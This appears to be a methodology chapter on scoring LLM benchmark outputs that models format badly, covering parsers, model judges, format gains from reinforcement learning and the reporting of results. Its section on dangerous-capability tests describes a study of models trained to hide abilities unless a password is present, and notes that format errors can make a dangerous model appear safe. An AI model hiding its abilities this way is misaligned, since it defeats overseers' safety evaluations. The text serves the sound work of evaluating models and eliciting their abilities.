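Log-probability scoring works even if a model never writes a permitted answer. Lee and Lim could have used it on the models they left out, by comparing the probabilities of A and B right after the last "Label:". A score well above 50% would have shown that a model had picked up the pattern, but a score near 50% would have been harder to interpret, because this method can also miss an ability that a model has.

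*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* contains a good example of both problems. It describes Cloe, a 752-million-parameter model. Cloe's developers made it by compressing Qwen3.5-0.8B, restricting most of the weights to three values, and retraining it on 72.4 million tokens. They call the original model the teacher.

Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU when it had to choose a letter, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose "A" for 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, or 98.6%, so the score mostly reflected how often A was the correct answer. Cloe might have been able to answer many of the questions correctly, but not by choosing a letter.

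The developers also tried continuation scoring, which applies log-probability scoring to the full text of each option, so the model doesn't need to use letters. Separately, they trained a linear probe on 8,000 other questions to read the correct answer from the model's final layer, and tested it on all of MMLU.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Cloe | Cloe after instruction tuning | Teacher | Number of questions |
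|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 22.97 | 24.31 | 44.72 | 14,042 |
| Linear probe | 26.68 | 26.19 | 43.76 | 14,042 |
| Continuation scoring | 27.3 (version not stated) | | 27.0 | Probably about 300 |

The probe suggests that most of the knowledge was gone. It recovered 44% of the answers from the teacher but only 26% from Cloe, barely more than guessing. The teacher's result shows that the method can find the answers when a model has them.

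After instruction tuning, Cloe chose "A" for only 48% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by just 1.3 points. If Cloe had been able to answer the questions and had merely overused one letter, choosing the other letters more often should have raised its accuracy much more.

Continuation scoring understated the teacher's ability. The teacher scored only 27% by continuation but 45% by letters, even though continuation scoring looks like the easier test. Cloe and its teacher got almost the same continuation score, so an evaluator who used only this method might have wrongly concluded that compression had not reduced Cloe's ability.

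The paper doesn't give the number of questions for continuation scoring, but the percentages in its tables are mostly multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 questions. The standard error for the teacher would then be about 2.6 points, far too small to explain an 18-point gap. The gap more likely arises because the probability of an option's text also depends on how common its wording is, and because some options make sense only next to the others.

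Continuation scoring worked on some other tests. On ARC-Challenge, the teacher scored 38.5% and Cloe 27.1%, which supports the view that Cloe had lost factual knowledge. A low score is evidence of missing ability only if the same method gives a good score to a model that has the ability. The teacher's score met that condition on ARC-Challenge but not on MMLU.

The probe isn't conclusive either. It could detect only simple patterns in the final layer, and it had to predict the correct letter. Wong and colleagues found that models can select an option before matching it to a letter. If compression damaged that matching step, Cloe's earlier layers could still contain some knowledge that this probe would miss. Probing those layers for the chosen option rather than its letter would test this.

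## How evaluators should score and report unreadable answers

Evaluators have to decide how to score outputs they can't read. Most benchmarks give them zero. Some researchers subtract further points for breaking the format, and others look for an answer in the text and mark that. If the hypothetical model X produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are readable and 48 of those are correct, its score can range from below 48% to 88% depending on the rule.

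### Choosing a rule

Scoring unreadable answers as zero makes sense when the score is meant to predict how useful a model will be in a product, where software can't use an answer it can't read. The rule is also easy to apply and leaves the evaluator no room to favour a model.

Such a test should copy the product closely. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to match real conditions of use as far as practical. That includes the parser, so if the product strips code fences, the test should too. Many products also query the model again when parsing fails. If model X had an independent 60% chance of a readable answer on each attempt, one retry would raise its valid rate to 84%, and its output accuracy from 48% to 67%. The gain would be smaller if the model kept failing on the same questions.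 A wrong answer in valid JSON triggers no retry, so it can do more harm than an unreadable one, although both score zero.

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, argue that following the output instructions is part of understanding a task. They draw on research into human learning, which treats misreading a question as a failure of understanding that comes before any attempt to solve it. They had nine models act as professionals, such as oncologists or credit analysts, and read tables of cases. The models had to return one label per case, in order and with no other text. This format matters a great deal because if a model returns 97 labels for 100 loan applications, nobody can tell which applicants it skipped.

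They scored the models by

penalised accuracy = accuracy − 0.5 × (1 − length F1) − 0.5 × share of labels outside the permitted set

Length F1 is 1 when a model gives the right number of labels and falls when it gives too many or too few. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost almost nothing to the penalties, while smaller open models such as Llama3-8B lost roughly 5–40%. Worked examples in the prompt helped some small models little or not at all with the format.

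Explanations around the answer probably account for little of this loss, because Li and colleagues had another model clean up every output before scoring. The remaining failures were mainly wrong counts and invented labels, which are closer to real mistakes in the task than a code fence is.

But their formula handles missing answers badly, because it calculates accuracy only for the positions a model filled in. A model that labels the first 10 of 100 cases correctly and then stops has 100% accuracy and a length F1 of 0.18, so it scores 59%. A model that labels all 100 cases and gets 55 right scores lower, at 55%. The formula also penalizes invented labels twice, since they already count as wrong in the accuracy. Measuring the share of all cases with the right label in the right place would avoid both problems.

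If a biology or mathematics test penalises format errors, its score combines knowledge of the subject with the ability to follow the format, and a reader can't separate the two. NAAIMES advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately, or at least to keep them from distorting the result. This advice favours scoring task accuracy, but a person or a program then has to find the answer in the text.

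A researcher studying how well models follow instructions can report the valid rate. It comes from the same outputs as output accuracy and task accuracy, so an evaluator can publish all three together.

### Looser parsers

A looser parser can recover many answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose destinations for a traveller from 300 airports and give each a probability. The original parser looked for one complete list in square brackets. If it found no such list, the new parser searched for separate JSON objects in the text, and then for phrases such as "Arrival" followed by an airport code. This raised the share of usable outputs from 15% (3 of 20) to 100%.

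The parser explains only part of the improvement. The researchers also raised the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096, which required generating new outputs, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of outputs.

The question was about preferences, so there was no answer key to check the extracted lists against. The repair also changed the model's apparent preferences, raising the number of distinct destinations from 27 to 131. Leaving out the 17 unreadable outputs would have hidden much of that variety, but a parser that picked up airports mentioned only in passing would exaggerate it. To check for this, evaluators have to compare a sample of the extracted lists with the original text.

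Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, made a similar repair on a much larger scale. Its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports new scores for all 3,751 models submitted to its public ranking. The mathematics test contained 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Each prompt included five worked examples that ended with a fixed sentence, and the old software looked for the model's answer only in that sentence.

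The new software, Math-Verify, recognised more ways of stating an answer and of writing the same quantity. Models gained 61 problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely between families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same.

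The old software plainly caused some of the errors. For example, it extracted only the 0 from an output whose answer was the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. Other changes involve a choice about which answers to accept. Math-Verify treats 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, but an examiner who wanted an exact answer might not. The announcement doesn't include the number of wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts.

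A better comparison tool can't correct a failure to extract the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify only on the text that their regular expression had extracted, and their automatic marks agreed with the reference judge on 73.3% of MATH outputs.

### Another model as judge

Evaluators who use a language model as judge don't have to write a rule for every possible phrasing, but the model has to be good enough at judging. The table shows how often several methods agreed with the reference judge in tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues.

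| Method | ARC-Challenge (%) | CoQA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression and comparison rules | 89.0 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 50.2 | 75.2 | 58.7 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained for marking | 98.1 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 65.4 | 31.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 99.1 | 80.9 | 93.6 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, 0.2B | 99.4 | 88.2 | 93.7 |

Without special training, Qwen-3 0.6B was a worse judge than the regular expression on two of these three benchmarks. JudgeLM, a family of models built for grading, also did badly. It gives marks from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated anything above 5 as correct. Its 31.8% agreement on CoQA was worse than tossing a coin, so that cutoff may have been wrong.

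BERT-as-a-Judge is a small model that classifies answers as right or wrong instead of writing text. It takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so evaluators don't need to rely on a regular expression to save computing time. However, it was trained on about a million labels from the same model that served as the reference judge, and it may have learned some of that model's mistakes. The reference judge agreed closely with human annotators, which limits this problem on similar tasks, but an evaluator with a new kind of question should check a sample by hand. NAAIMES recommends the same check for any automatic scoring.

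### A second turn

An evaluator can also return an unreadable answer to the model and ask it to rewrite the answer in the required format. Lee and colleagues found that answering first and formatting second usually improved accuracy. But the second turn also gives the model another chance to answer. If none of model X's 40 unreadable outputs contained an answer and the model guessed among four options in the second turn, its score would rise by 10 points.

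If the evaluator uses a second turn to have the model reformat unreadable answers, a model that fails more often also gets more chances to change its answer. To check whether this affects the results, the evaluator can give the second turn to the readable outputs as well. If the model changes many of those answers, the second turn is affecting the answers as well as their format. The evaluator can also read the first output and accept the reformatted answer only if it was already there.

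### Prompts tuned for one model

Changing the prompt can fix the output format without changing the scoring, but it makes models harder to compare. With Galeone and colleagues' short JSON prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.4% on GSM8K and Gemma 2 9B scored 0%. If they had optimised the prompt for Gemma alone, Gemma would have led by 87.4% to 44.4%. With an optimised prompt for each model, Gemma led by only 3 points. Using the same prompt for both models was therefore no fairer than tuning the prompt for only one of them.

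NAAIMES distinguishes between producing outputs and marking them. Marking should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. A shared prompt is the right test for a company that will send the same prompt to whichever model it buys.

Where prompts differ between models, the evaluator should make the same number of attempts at a prompt for each model, using the same practice questions, which must be separate from the test. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 test questions. If their random errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average. In practice the errors would partly overlap because the questions are the same, but the best prompt's score would still be too high.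 NAAIMES also calls for a record of each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### Format learning mistaken for better reasoning

Training can change the format too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a program finds the right answer in its output. This teaches the model to put its answers where the program can find them, as well as to get them right. If a parser missed many of the original model's answers, the trained model may seem to reason much better when it has mainly learned the format.

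Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this by scoring the same outputs twice. On one ARC-Challenge question, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B", while a version trained by reinforcement learning put the B in a box. A parser that reads only boxes showed a gain of 30.6 points over 500 such questions. Lyu's own parser, which also reads answers stated in the text, showed a gain of 9.8. The difference is the format gain:

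format gain = gain with the original parser − gain with a parser that reads both forms

Lyu compared four pairs of original and trained 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks that weren't part of their mathematical training. Scoring the answers with Lyu's parser reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the apparent improvement came from formatting. The figure was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

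Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the outputs without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written them. Based on their readings, the share was 77%. No person checked the outputs, but the close agreement makes it unlikely that Lyu's parser created the result.

The parser can determine whether training appears to help. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, two public parsers that read only boxed answers showed a gain of 30.6 points. A third, which also looks for letters in the text, showed a gain of 1.0. A fourth showed a loss of 1.8 because it looks for a line beginning "Answer:", which the prompt hadn't requested.

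These figures don't show how much of any published gain came from format, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some parsers to benchmarks for which their developers don't use them. The result also doesn't extend to the only larger pair with a gain to analyse, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method and its original version. Format accounted for 2.1% of that gain (95% confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The original version already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

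Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar pattern in a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Short training raised its output accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of outputs with the required answer tags from 9.2% to 53.3%, while its task accuracy changed much less. After another 2,000 training steps, task accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and output accuracy reached the same level. The model was then solving more problems and no longer losing points because of the format.

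A reward for format alone can also raise scores. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), such a reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's share of correctly formatted answers on 500 MATH problems from 87.3% to 96.3%, and its accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If badly formatted answers had all been marked wrong but were actually correct as often as the others, better formatting alone would have raised accuracy to about 68%, which would explain most of the gain.

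In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower scores for the original models than the model developers or standardised tests did. Some of the trained models scored lower than the originals did when tested properly. Those papers therefore gave weak evidence of improved reasoning, but the essay can't show how the trained models would have scored in the better set-up because it compares published figures from different set-ups.

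Other experiments suggest that format is only part of the explanation. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that its training method generally did better than a reward for format alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), scores on several mathematics benchmarks kept rising after the number of boxed answers had levelled off.

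Researchers can check for format gains without retraining. Lyu recommends naming the parser, reporting how many of the original model's answers it could read, and rescoring the stored outputs with a second parser.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. On these tests, an error that lowers the score can make a dangerous model look safe.

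Suppose developers will release model X only if it scores below 50%. If unreadable answers get zero, it scores 48% and can be released. But its task accuracy is about 76%, estimated by reading a sample of those answers. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could read its answers even if they weren't valid JSON.

The format matters more when the model works as an agent, because a badly formed command to other software stops the work. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to write commands correctly, and its developers can't withdraw the copies. Testing only the released version would then understate the risk.

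METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes this into account in its guidelines on elicitation. They classify failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small amount of training or a software fix would remove them in almost any task. METR lists failure to follow simple formatting among these. The evaluator can correct the failure and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
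- Real failures have no obvious fix. An example is reasoning incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but leave those that remain in the final test.
- Tradeoffs are easy to fix in one kind of task, but the fix may cause problems in another. The evaluator can treat them as spurious, or try to fix them on practice tasks and count any that remain as real failures.

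METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and has not tested whether the categories are valid. The evidence on formatting mostly supports its classification. One added instruction fixed most of Gemma's code-fence problems, and Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of internal features, mainly ones related to formatting, occurred in the first 50 training steps.

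Some format failures may reflect a real limit on what a model can do. A model that loses count in a table of 100 cases may also lose track of the steps in a long plan. METR warns that treating real failures as spurious can overstate a model's ability. Counting every unreadable output as a success would give model X a score of 88%, although about 30% of those outputs contained no right answer.

That generous score is still useful as a first check. If a model stays below the limit even when every unreadable answer counts as right, those answers can't be hiding a dangerous level of ability on that test. If the score reaches or exceeds the limit, the evaluator has to read the outputs or repair the format.

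Evaluators can make the repair by fine-tuning the model on harmless questions in the required format. METR recommends at least basic instruction-following fine-tuning before a test. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. The result applies only indirectly to a model that writes bad JSON, since that model wasn't trained to hide its abilities, but it shows that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

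### A report for one model

The table below shows what an evaluator could report for an invented small model. The test has 1,000 four-option questions, with each letter correct equally often. In the first version, the model has to answer in JSON. In the second, the evaluator turns each question into one true and one false statement and asks the model to answer "yes" or "no" to each.

The parser could read 700 of the JSON outputs, and 434 of those were right. A person read the other 300 without seeing the answer key and found 135 right answers, 105 wrong ones and 60 outputs with no answer.

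| | Four options in JSON | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Valid rate | 70.0% | 100% |
| Output accuracy | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| Task accuracy | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| Outputs with no answer | 6.0% | 0% |
| Task accuracy, corrected for chance | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| Distribution of readable answers | A 31%, B 27%, C 24%, D 18% | Yes 70%, no 30% |
| Accuracy on true and false statements | Not applicable | 90% and 50% |

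The correction for chance is

corrected score = (right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)) / number of outputs

where k is the number of options. It matches the earlier formula when every output contains an answer. Outputs with no answer count as neither right nor wrong, because the model made no guess that could have been lucky. For the JSON version, this gives (569 − 371 / 3) / 1,000 = 44.5%.

The report should also include the exact prompts, decoding settings, token limit and parser version, so that someone else could rescore the stored outputs.

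In the JSON version, the 13.5-point gap between output accuracy and task accuracy consists of correct answers that the parser could not read, so a safety evaluator should not interpret the gap as a lack of ability.

After correction for chance, the yes-or-no score of 70.0% is lower than the JSON score, partly because the model says "yes" too often. By the signal detection formula, it would score about 74% without that preference, or 48% after correction. That is only slightly above the 44.5% the evaluator had already found by reading the original outputs.
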